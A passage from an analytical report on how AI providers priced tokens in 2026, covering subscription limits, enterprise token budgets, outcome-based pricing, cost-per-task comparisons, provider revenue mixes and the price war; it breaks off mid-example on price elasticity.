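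If a $200 plan covers about $4,000 worth of tokens, as the estimates above suggest, a $200 credit would have paid for only a twentieth of what a subscriber could previously do with scripts.

On the day the change was due, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) announced that the change was on hold and that "for now, nothing has changed". In October the company added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, this time without taking anything away. Scripts that run under a subscriber's own login still count against the subscription limits. Anthropic may try again, since it said only that nothing had changed "for now", and the economic argument for the May plan still holds because scripts can run all night, unlike people.

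### The companies that paid by use

Large employers had less protection from metered billing, and some had been encouraging staff to use as much AI as possible. Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and ranked staff by AI use on an internal leaderboard. By April it had spent its whole AI budget for 2026, according to *叫停Token排名、设定支出上限……巨头开始审视AI账单* (黄, 2026). About 95% of its more than 5,000 engineers were using AI tools every month. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that the company could not yet clearly link higher token spending to better results for customers.

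Uber then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month for each coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2026). Willison calculated that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States. If 5,000 engineers all reached the limit on one tool, Uber would pay $90 million a year, less than 3% of the $3.4 billion it spent on research and development in 2025. So the cap mainly protects Uber against extreme bills rather than marking a retreat from AI.

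In May, Microsoft told most of its developers who had Claude Code that they would lose it and had until 30 June to move to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* attributes the decision to rising costs. But Microsoft was also replacing a competitor's product with its own, which it might have wanted to do regardless of cost.

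Leaderboards that rank staff by token use turned out to be an expensive way to encourage AI use. They reward the staff who waste the most tokens, and under metered billing the employer pays for every pointless task. Some Amazon employees had agents carry out pointless tasks to climb the company's ranking, KiroRank. Amazon scrapped the ranking and began to look at how often engineers put working code into use. Duolingo, the language-learning company, stopped counting AI use in performance reviews. At the Chinese games company miHoYo, an engineer set several agents to work together, and they ran up a bill of 2 million yuan, about $280,000, in one night.

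Altman acknowledged the problem in early June, at an OpenAI event on AI at work. He said that at the start of the year customers had been happy with their spending and never brought it up. Now it was "all of a sudden, a huge issue", and the complaint "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1" had become a meme. He promised more ways to get value for less money. Axios reports that in the same week he told companies to prepare for AI that runs constantly without prompting, which would increase the usage they pay for.

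Altman put average use worldwide at about 100,000 tokens per person a month, and use by the heaviest user inside OpenAI at about 100 billion. He said, to his embarrassment, that someone elsewhere used even more. Tom's Hardware reported that the team of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, used 603 billion tokens in a month and spent $1.3 million, or $2.16 per million tokens. At that rate, the average person's use would cost 22 cents a month and that of OpenAI's heaviest user $216,000, so no single monthly fee could suit both.

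### Where metering took hold

By December, large companies were the customers most likely to pay per token. Anthropic charges Enterprise customers a fee per seat and bills all their tokens separately at API prices. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* sets prices in dollars per million tokens for similar agreements. These customers use a lot of tokens, their usage varies widely among staff, and their finance departments can set budgets and investigate unexpected charges.

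Individuals mostly kept a monthly fee, but companies changed the unit in which they measured the allowance, which changed how many jobs a heavy user could run within it. This supports Altman's prediction only in part. The token became the common measure of use at GitHub, MiniMax and OpenAI within a few months, but most subscribers still pay nothing extra for another token until they reach a limit. GitHub went furthest by making the allowance's value at API prices equal to the monthly fee.

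The strongest objections came from customers who couldn't tell what they would get for their money. MiniMax gave them no warning, and OpenAI gave them no figures. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi uses this uncertainty to sell its monthly plan. It says that pay-as-you-go pricing makes the cost of every use of a model uncertain, and that AI should be available to everyone "like water and electricity" at a predictable price. Altman used the same comparison to argue for metered billing. Xiaomi's plan also converts tokens into credits, though.

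Budgets and caps reduce the risk of a large metered bill, but they don't make the work more predictable. If an agent reaches its cap halfway through a job, the customer has to pay for an unfinished job. This is one reason some sellers began offering a price for the finished job instead.

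## Charging for finished work instead of tokens

Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, argued for charging by results in a podcast interview released on 10 March 2026, the day before Altman spoke at BlackRock's summit. Taylor also co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents that handle customer service and sales for other companies. In Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents* (2026), he told Stripe's co-founder John Collison that Sierra uses outcome pricing wherever it can, so a client pays only when the AI completes an agreed task. The client pays a pre-negotiated rate if Sierra's agent resolves a customer's case without human help, and nothing if the agent has to pass the case to a person. For sales, Sierra takes a commission.

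### Taylor's argument and his forecast

Taylor doubts that a client can learn much about the value of an agent's work from the number of tokens it uses. He asked Collison to imagine an agent that brought Stripe a tenth as much new business while using a hundredth of the tokens. That agent would be ten times as productive per token, but Stripe would care far more about the lost business. He also recalled a story about an Apple manager who asked programmers to report how many lines of code they had written. One of them had just made a program shorter, so he reported a negative number.

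Outcome pricing also shifts the cost of wasted tokens from the client to the seller. If Sierra resolves the same cases with half the tokens, it keeps the saving. Taylor thinks outcome pricing makes sellers more helpful too. When a large software project fails, he said, the software company, the firm that installed it and the client tend to blame one another. A seller that earns nothing until the agent works has a strong reason to help the client get it running.

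Collison pointed out that most people who visit a property website don't buy a house, though the visit may still have been useful, so it is unclear how a company that charges for outcomes would price it. Taylor agreed that there was no great way yet to price outcomes for every type of agent, and said that sellers could always fall back on charging for use. In March, then, he recommended outcome pricing for work with a measurable result and hoped that more work would become measurable.

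He went further in July, when many companies were worried about their token bills. According to 许's *AI将转向“按结果付费”*, he told CNBC that businesses would eventually pay for results and leave other companies to manage the tokens. His examples were Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers and had begun managing token use for its clients, and Ramp, whose financial software had a new tool for tracking token spending. He expected that within 12 months IT departments would have one product for marketing and another for software engineers, and no reason to think about the word "token".

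The article's summary presents this as a prediction that token billing will end within a year. *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (Chang, 2026) describes a milder forecast, that IT teams will focus more on outcome pricing and on uses specific to their industries. The difference matters for Altman's claim because a law firm that uses Harvey may never see a token count, but whoever supplies Harvey's models still has to charge Harvey for them. Customers like the law firm could move to outcome pricing, as Taylor predicts, while model providers still sell tokens, as Altman claims.

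The 12 months run until July 2027. Ramp is an odd example, because a company that buys a tool for tracking tokens is still thinking about them. Taylor also stands to gain if he is right, because Sierra already sells what he expects everyone to buy.

### What counts as success, and who pays for failure

A contract that charges for outcomes has to define them. When Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023, it charged 99 cents per resolution. A case counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. The second test also counts people who give up in frustration. A stricter contract could cancel the charge if the same person came back with the same problem within a week.

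Other sellers avoid the difficulty by charging for each job, whatever the outcome. eesel's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* lists the company's own price as one credit per ticket or chat. This protects the client from paying more when a conversation uses an unexpected number of tokens, but the client still pays for tickets that aren't resolved.

Somebody also has to decide whether the agent met the definition. The seller usually has the fullest record of what the agent did, but it also has an interest in the verdict. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advises customers to define "done" for one kind of work and measure it in the system where the work happens. Her examples are a resolved support issue, a code change that passes its tests, and a contract reviewed accurately and on time. A computer can run the tests in seconds, but checking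 a contract review for accuracy may take a second lawyer nearly as long as the review itself.

Suppose a support case takes five exchanges like the help-desk request priced earlier, using about 60 cents of GPT-6.2 Astra tokens in total. One seller charges the customer what the tokens cost, and another charges $1 for each case its agent resolves. The table shows the bill for 100 cases and how outcome pricing divides the cost of failure between buyer and seller.

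| Cases resolved | Client pays for tokens | Client pays per resolution | Outcome seller's profit after tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60 | $40 | −$20 |
| 60 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| 70 | $60 | $70 | $10 |
| 90 | $60 | $90 | $30 |

Under outcome pricing, the client's bill rises with the number of cases the agent resolves. The client still bears some of the cost of failure, because its own staff have to finish the remaining cases. If that costs $6 a case, an agent that resolves only 40 of 100 cases leaves the client with $360 of work, far more than the $20 the client saves on the agent's bill.

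The seller is often better able to carry the remaining risk. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) says an agent's token use on the same task can vary 30-fold between runs. A seller with thousands of similar cases can rely on the average, while a client with a few large jobs cannot. The same variation makes a fixed price dangerous for the seller when jobs are large and rare, which is probably one reason outcome pricing began with customer service.

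### OpenAI's outcome deals

OpenAI now offers this kind of contract itself. In August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that in recent months the company had let some major customers pay only for completed tasks, such as handling customer-support interactions. Salesforce and other AI sellers were starting to try the same.

These contracts matter more to Altman's claim than Sierra's do, because OpenAI is a model provider selling directly to the customer. If the AI fails, OpenAI receives nothing for the tokens it produced. But OpenAI offers these contracts only to some large customers, and the reported example is the sort of work Taylor considered easiest to measure. OpenAI still charges by the token on its ordinary price list.

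In January, OpenAI had said it expected outcome pricing to appear alongside licensing and agreements based on intellectual property as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling, and that all three would "share in the value created" (Peters, 2026, *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*). That is more ambitious than charging a fee for each support case. If OpenAI took a share of the revenue from a successful drug, its income would barely depend on the number of tokens used to find it.

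### Cost per task

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also encouraged customers to judge models by cost per task, the total spent to get one acceptable result. This is a way to compare models, but customers are still billed for tokens, including those used in failed attempts.

Friar made the argument twice in July. In the scorecard, she said that a model with cheap tokens may need more attempts, time or human review, while one with expensive tokens may finish the job in one attempt. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she added that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake". Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch New Metric* (2026) describes an interview in which Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, made a similar argument. He regards token cost as a proxy for how much AI a company uses, and thinks the cost of finishing a task is a better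 guide.

Friar's method is to add up everything a company spends on a type of work, including staff time, and divide the total by the number of results that were good enough. To estimate the figure before doing the work, a buyer can use a formula:

**cost per success = (token cost + checking cost) ÷ chance of success**

The division accounts for failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to produce one good result, and the customer pays for the tokens and the checking on every attempt.

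Suppose one model uses 10 cents of tokens per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while another uses 50 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person spends $1 worth of time checking each attempt, a good result costs $1.10 ÷ 0.5 = $2.20 from the first model and $1.50 ÷ 0.9 = $1.67 from the second. The second model's tokens cost five times as much per attempt, but its finished work is 24% cheaper. Which model is cheaper per good result depends on the cost of checking.

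| Cost of checking one attempt | 10-cent model, 50% success | 50-cent model, 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.20 | $0.56 |
| $0.40 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1.00 | $2.20 | $1.67 |
| $10.00 | $20.20 | $11.67 |

The cheap model costs less overall whenever checking its output costs less than 40 cents. That favours using it for code with automatic tests but not for legal advice. For many companies, tokens are the smaller part of the expense. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that they make up only 20–25% of the variable cost of running AI.

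The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model often fails repeatedly on the same hard task. If the cheap model can do only 50 of 100 tasks, retrying the other 50 once costs $55, including checking, and produces nothing. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every mistake. A wrong figure in published accounts may cost far more than the tokens and checking combined.

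Many companies would give the job to a person after the first failure instead of trying again. If the person costs $10, the average task costs $6.10 with the cheap model ($1.10 plus half of $10) and $2.50 with the expensive one ($1.50 plus a tenth of $10). PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that a cheap model can cost more once a buyer counts the human time spent on its failures.

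### The sellers' interest, and other people's measurements

Cost per task is a sensible measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic promoted it at a moment that was convenient for them. According to Wallstreetcn, Meta and SpaceX were selling tokens very cheaply, and data from Ramp showed existing customers turning to cheaper open-weight models. A company with expensive models prefers a comparison that counts token price as only one factor. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, summed up the American labs' message as being that open-weight tokens are like cheap toilet paper, in that they do the job but you need more of them.

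When Taylor gave his July interview, the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which reportedly matched the best American models at a lower cost. Taylor also said it was still unclear whether K3 would be cheaper to use. That was a fair question, but it applies to OpenAI's models as well.

Friar's scorecard compares GPT-5.6 Sol favourably with Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Sol scored 72.7% and Fable 5 scored 69.9%, and OpenAI estimated that Sol's API cost was 36.2% lower. Dividing each model's cost by its success rate increases the difference only to about 39%, so nearly all of Sol's advantage came from cheaper attempts rather than a higher success rate.

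Rayan Krishnan, who runs the testing company Vals AI, objects that labs often report results on their own internal tests, which makes a like-for-like comparison impossible. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, runs every model on the same tasks. Its August figures, as reported in *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026), were $1.04 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

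These results support part of the labs' argument, because token prices would have predicted them badly. When they came out, Sol and Opus 5 had almost the same token prices, according to the dated price list in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Yet Opus 5 cost about twice as much per task. Fable 5's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 5's, but its tasks cost only 35% more.

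The results give less support to the idea that expensive models usually pay for themselves. GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)* reports that the average task in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests cost $3.15 on Fable 5 and 3 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. (Fable 5's figure differs from Solovey's, perhaps because the tests or settings had changed.) Both figures are the cost of an attempt, right or wrong, and exclude the cost of checking the answer. Even if Fable 5 never failed and checking cost $1 an attempt, DeepSeek's model would be cheaper per correct answer as long as it succeeded more than a quarter of the time. If checking cost $10, it would have to succeed 76% of the time.

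OpenAI has also used cost per task to promote a cheap model. Its *From Capability to Utility* says that GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. Token price still mattered a lot to such results. Woolf points out that on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the 80% price cut in July.

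Customers have been reluctant to pay for the most expensive model. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that Fable 5 reached 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic within two months and then stalled. Ramp, which collected the data, concluded that Fable 5 had shown the limit of what companies would pay for AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* suggests that use was probably even lower elsewhere, because the customers in this sample lean towards technology firms. But a buyer who followed Friar's advice might use Fable 5 only for the hardest tenth of the work, which would also produce a share of about 11%. Companies were not giving up on AI, either. In July, the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data spent a median of $7,400 per employee on it.

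The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Nexithon Technologies describes a study of six models in which changing the program that directed them, but not the models themselves, cut the cost per task by 41%, from about 21 cents to 12. Friar gives an example from OpenAI, which improved how GPT-5.6 Sol retained its reasoning and managed long histories. The changes raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. A customer with good engineers can therefore lower its cost per task without waiting for a price cut.

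### Altman's plan to price by task

In an interview with Collison released on 29 October, Altman said he very much disliked billing by the token, according to Huxiu's condensed Chinese translation. OpenAI had planned to drop token billing for its next generation of models and charge one overall price for each task, but customers objected strongly. They said they would rather pay by the token, even if padded answers made that more expensive, than accept a price whose basis they couldn't see. The original English may have been milder or sharper, but Cheeky Pint titled that part of the conversation "Token pricing is fake".

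If OpenAI had gone ahead, Altman would have dropped metered pricing within a year of saying the company would sell intelligence on a meter. OpenAI kept it because customers objected. They wanted their usage counted because they didn't trust the alternative, a reason Altman hadn't given in March.

A price per task lets customers know the bill for a job in advance, instead of only the rate per token. But they still have reasons to prefer paying by the token. They can lower the bill by shortening their instructions, using the cache or choosing a smaller model, and they can compare the rate with a competitor's. Under a price per task, the provider decides where one task ends and the next begins, and how difficult each one is. The customer can't tell whether a high price reflects a hard job or the provider's guess about how much the customer is willing to pay.

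The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gives software companies advice that would justify this suspicion. Its *You Are Not a Model. Don't Price Per Token* recommends that companies building products on AI models set prices based on what the work is worth to customers, what customers are willing to pay and what competitors charge. If the models then get cheaper, the seller may be able to keep part of the saving.

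That saving could be large. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates from Artificial Analysis's data that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. At that pace, a support case that needs 60 cents of tokens today would need 2 cents next year. A client paying for tokens would get the whole reduction. If the client instead paid a fixed $1 fee, the seller would keep the reduction until they renegotiated, and its margin would grow from 40 cents to 98. Competition should eventually bring the fee down, but long contracts would slow this.

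The October story and the August deals are compatible. OpenAI offers customers outcome pricing as an option for support cases, which are either resolved or not. The plan that customers rejected would apparently have replaced token billing for all kinds of work. It might not have been outcome pricing, since a seller can charge a fixed price for a task even when the model fails.

Altman also described a simpler way to control spending. He said a customer can tell an agent to do the best job it can with $10,000 of computing, and the model will keep to the limit. This caps the bill without requiring anyone to define success, but the customer has to accept whatever $10,000 buys.

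### What each kind of seller gains from

A provider that bills by the token profits from wordy answers, even if it counts the tokens honestly. Customers who measure cost per task have some protection, because unnecessary reasoning raises that cost and makes a competitor look better.

Outcome pricing stops rewarding the seller for wordy answers but gives it a reason to prefer easy cases. A password reset might take five exchanges with GPT-6 Luna, cost about a cent, and earn the same $1 as a complicated billing dispute. The seller gains from contracts with many password resets. If it can choose which cases its agent attempts, it also gains from passing difficult ones to the client's staff immediately. The client may end up paying $1 each for answers that a good help page could have provided for free. Charging different rates for different kinds of case would reduce the problem, but the two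 sides would then have to agree on how to classify each case.

A seller that charges for outcomes may also give up on hard cases too early. Suppose 30 cents of extra reasoning would raise the chance of resolving a hard case by ten percentage points. With a fee of $1 per resolved case, the seller would spend 30 cents to gain 10 cents on average, so it would stop. The client's staff cost $6 a case, so the same reasoning would save the client 60 cents on average, and a client paying by the token would buy it. The seller would have reason to continue only if the fee were at least $3, and the client would then pay half of what it saves on every resolved case, including easy ones such as password resets.

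Outcomes are harder to price when they are loosely defined. Taylor likened outcome pricing to online advertising's change from paying each time an ad appeared to paying for each click. Clicks were closer to what advertisers wanted, but they weren't sales, and some websites made money by faking them. A resolved case has the same weakness if "resolved" means only that the customer stopped writing. Clients can check by reading a sample of the conversations and tracking how many people contact them again. They would need to do much the same checking if they paid by the token, but to judge how much the work cost rather than whether it was done.

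## How well the claim fits the main providers

Anthropic fits Altman's description better than OpenAI does. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 79% of it from customers who pay by use. OpenAI doesn't publish an equivalent figure, but a large part of its income comes from monthly fees. Google and Meta also sell tokens, but they earn most of their money from advertising.

### OpenAI

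Ed Zitron, a journalist and harsh critic of the AI industry, made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified the documents. His article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported a net loss of about $38.5 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reported revenue of $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Enterprise DNA puts research and development at $19.18 billion, sales and marketing at $5.73 billion and the operating loss at $20.92 billion. The net loss exceeded the operating loss mainly because OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company led to non-cash accounting charges.

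OpenAI's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 70% higher than in all of 2025. In its profile *OpenAI*, Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts revenue at $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports about $10 billion for the third.

OpenAI doesn't publish a current split of its revenue between subscriptions, the API and advertising. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* reported that Friar listed all three as sources of income in January. Business customers now bring in more than half of the total, according to Sacra, but businesses that buy ChatGPT seats pay a fixed fee per seat. Individuals who buy credits add to the metered revenue, though probably not by much. The metered share of OpenAI's revenue is therefore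 likely to be under half, but how far under is unknown.

Advertising still brings in a small share of OpenAI's revenue. On 31 August the company announced that annualised revenue from ChatGPT's ads had reached $1 billion, less than 200 days after they began. That is about 2% of its total annualised revenue. Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026) says that advertisers pay for most of the ads by the click or by results.

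OpenAI's accounting may understate how much of its business is selling tokens. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this is why press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion when its own method gives $50 billion. Cloud companies mostly sell access to models by the token. If 40% of the $50 billion were metered, and all of the missing $20 billion were too, the metered share would rise from 40% to 57% under Anthropic's method.

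### Anthropic

Anthropic had to describe its revenue in much more detail in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they consume. An amendment a week later extended the accounts to the end of September. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the nine-month totals as $26.3 billion from consumption and $6.9 billion from subscriptions.

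Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives the third-quarter results. Consumption brought in about $13.2 billion, or 78% of the quarter's revenue, compared with 80% in the first half. Subscriptions brought in about $3.7 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. If Altman's claim is read as a prediction about billing, the metered share would have to rise, but it fell at Anthropic, the company that fits the claim best. The change was small and covers only one quarter, but it is at odds with a forecast in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, where an interviewee named Rolfes said he expected Anthropic to do away with subscriptions.

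Some of the consumption revenue doesn't come purely from charging per token. Anthropic charges by the hour to host agents, for example. It has also been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. A customer below its minimum pays nothing extra for another token, much like a subscriber below the limit on a flat plan. These contracts remain a modest part of the business. By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future spending, which is less than Anthropic earned in that quarter.

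Anthropic's metered income comes mostly from a small number of companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, including about 250 above $10 million. By Sacra's figures, the 11,900 accounted for 74% of revenue and some 40 million smaller customers for the rest. Some of the large customers are software companies that build Claude into their own products, so a token that Anthropic sells by the meter may reach its user as part of another company's monthly plan.

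### Google and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about three-quarters of its $350 billion revenue from advertising in 2024 and about 12% from Google Cloud, according to its annual report. Google sells Gemini by the token mainly through Google Cloud, which also sells storage, databases and much else, so tokens made up less than an eighth of Alphabet's revenue. The cloud share has probably grown since 2024, but not enough to make tokens Alphabet's main source of revenue. Meta earned about 98% of its 2024 revenue from advertising, according to its annual report.

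Both companies use models mainly to improve things they already sell or give away. Google can put Gemini into Search, its office software, Android phones and the Chrome browser, and the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. Users pay nothing for AI answers in Search, and Google earns money if they click on an advertisement. Altman's words about a meter don't describe this business, though one can still say that it depends on producing tokens, roughly as a newspaper's business depends on printing pages.

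Google also earns money from tokens that Anthropic sells. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and Kahn says Anthropic owes much of what it has promised its cloud suppliers no matter how little its customers use. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and offers Claude alongside Gemini on its cloud. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a token sale but keeps Anthropic as a cloud customer.

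### Chinese and open-weight providers

SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, may be the purest seller of tokens. It rents chips, runs open-weight models such as DeepSeek's on them rather than training its own, and bills developers by the token. *没人逃得过Token账单* (霍, 2026) summarises the prospectus that SiliconFlow filed in Hong Kong on 30 June. Token sales made up 52.9% of its 2025 revenue of 55.3 million yuan (about $8 million). The rest came from software licences and installation for customers who run models on their own machines.

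SiliconFlow's token business, the part of the company that matches Altman's description, lost 1.19 yuan for every yuan it took in, before any spending on research. The company has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, and rent made up 87% of its cost of sales. It also gave free users vouchers worth more than 54 million yuan to get them to try the service. Its licences, by contrast, had a gross margin of 82.5%.

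ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sells models by the token through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. 霍 reports that Volcano Engine had nearly half of the Chinese market for cloud-hosted models in 2025 but earned only about 1.5 billion yuan from it, and the target for 2026 is ten times that amount. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, sells subscriptions instead. On 24 June it added monthly plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan (about $10, $30 and $74) and kept a free version. In an online poll two months earlier, 88,000 of 91,000 people had opposed charging.

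Doubao's costs explain why ByteDance introduced a flat subscription fee. Its models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day by June. At an assumed cost of 4 yuan per million tokens, that would come to 720 million yuan a day, or 263 billion a year, which is hard to believe when ByteDance planned to invest 200 billion yuan in equipment of every kind in 2026. 霍's more cautious estimate starts at 130 million yuan a day. Covering even that would take the fees of 57 million subscribers on the cheapest plan. Because ByteDance charges these subscribers a flat fee instead of billing them by the token, its consumer business now looks more like OpenAI's than like a power company's.

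| Provider | What customers pay for | Share of revenue billed by use | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, API, credits, ads, a few outcome-priced contracts | Not disclosed; ads about 2% | August–October 2026, Caixin and Mills |
| Anthropic | API and business use, subscriptions | 79%, mostly tokens | January–September 2026, Sacra |
| Google (Alphabet) | Ads, cloud services, subscriptions, devices | Token share not separated; all of Google Cloud was about 12% | 2024, annual report |
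| Meta | Ads | Token share not separated; everything except ads was about 2% | 2024, annual report |
| ByteDance | Ads, Doubao plans, tokens through Volcano Engine | Not disclosed | July 2026, 霍 |
| SiliconFlow | Tokens, software licences | 52.9% | 2025, 霍 |

### Are tokens interchangeable?

China's phone companies have come closest to selling tokens as a utility sells power. In May, China Telecom offered 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan, or about 15 US cents per million, and China Mobile soon made its own offer. The two companies already bill hundreds of millions of people for data in much the same way. But they have no leading models of their own, so they have little control over the price of the tokens they sell. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, warned that companies could not simply repeat the subsidies and price-cutting of the mobile-data years.

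Open-weight models make this kind of trade possible. Any company with enough chips can run Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a token from one host is worth nearly the same as a token from another. Fireworks, an American host, does however offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data, which may matter more to a bank than a few cents per million tokens. A host with nothing special to offer has to follow the market, as SiliconFlow does when DeepSeek cuts its prices.

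Tokens from different models mostly aren't interchangeable the way electricity is. 霍 describes unofficial resellers in China that charge for Claude or another top model and secretly send the request to a cheaper one. Nobody can cheat a household this way with electricity, because one kilowatt-hour is as good as another. But the fraud works only if customers don't notice the difference, so for a good deal of ordinary work the cheaper model's tokens must be close to a substitute for the expensive one's.

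How interchangeable tokens are therefore depends on the job. If ten models can sort complaints into categories equally well, a buyer can choose the cheapest and switch next month, but if only one model can find a fault in a large program, its tokens have no substitute at any price. As cheap models improve, buyers can choose among several models for more jobs, which is the direction Altman predicted.

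### The price war

Several companies tried to push prices down faster in 2026. Meta and SpaceX undercut the established sellers during the summer. DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, released in April, cost a small fraction as much as Anthropic's best model, according to 张 in *OpenAI、Anthropic推出新指标*. OpenAI sharply cut the price of its smallest model in July. In September Anthropic kept the headline price of its new Fable 5.1 unchanged but cut the price of cached input from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, Forkast reports. That cut would reduce the cached-input cost of the 100-step coding session described earlier, which reprocesses 9.9 million tokens, from $9.90 to $2.48.

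Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

Ramp has the best data on how buyers responded. 张 reports that adoption of OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed by the summer, while existing customers moved to cheaper open-weight models. Companies also used Fable 5 less than its 11% share of spending on Claude suggests, because its tokens cost twice as much as those of Opus 5. If the other 89% had all gone on Opus 5, Fable 5 would have supplied about 6% of the tokens.

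Ramp's data had looked quite different in April, when Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time even though its models were among the most expensive, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Axios also quotes a buyer who said that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

Token counts can overstate the shift to cheap models. In the week to 18 August, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But a million output tokens cost about $1.20 on Luna and $25 on Opus 5. At those prices, Opus 5 would bring in about twice as much money as Luna from a tenth as many output tokens.

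Price may not have been the main reason Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames quality. He says people disliked several Opus releases in a row while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with how Fable retains data and a possible summer lull. If he is right, customers switched because they saw a difference between the providers' tokens, rather than to get the same thing at a lower price.

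### Why customers stay

A small lead in test scores can be enough to keep customers. The Economic Observer's *白嫖AI的日子，彻底结束了* (2026) argues that people pay more than ten times as much for GPT or Claude as for rivals that score only 5–10% lower because many jobs require a minimum level of quality. In 2012 AlexNet, the program that set off the boom in neural networks, recognised 84.7% of images in a well-known contest, up from 74.3% for the previous year's winner. Tasks such as spotting pedestrians needed about 80%, so the ten-point gain made the technology accurate enough to use in products.

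The argument explains high prices well, but it also implies that they should end once a cheap model crosses the same threshold, because the leader's extra points are then worth little for that job. An expensive provider therefore has to keep finding harder jobs that only its newest model can do.

Tools and stored data also keep customers from leaving, at least for a while. Claude keeps project files, memories and reusable instructions that a company has built up over months, and it connects to the company's documents and programs. A company that leaves has to rebuild much of this elsewhere. Habit also keeps customers, and Friar used it as a selling point in January, saying that use becomes "deeper and more persistent" as AI systems turn into a habit. The customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it, which suggests that they aren't leaving in large numbers.

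Many large buyers use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them when a new release changes which is better. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its own model on top of one of Moonshot's, which gives it more control over its costs. Some buyers move their spending for reasons other than price. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing product for lawyers, whereas power companies rarely compete with the businesses they supply.

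### What a price cut does to profit

A provider's revenue is the number of tokens it sells multiplied by the average price, so a price cut raises revenue only if the provider sells enough extra tokens. Price elasticity is roughly the percentage by which the number of tokens sold rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, revenue stays the same.

Suppose a provider sells 100 trillion tokens a month at an average of $2 per million, and each million costs $1 to produce. The provider then cuts its price by 25%.

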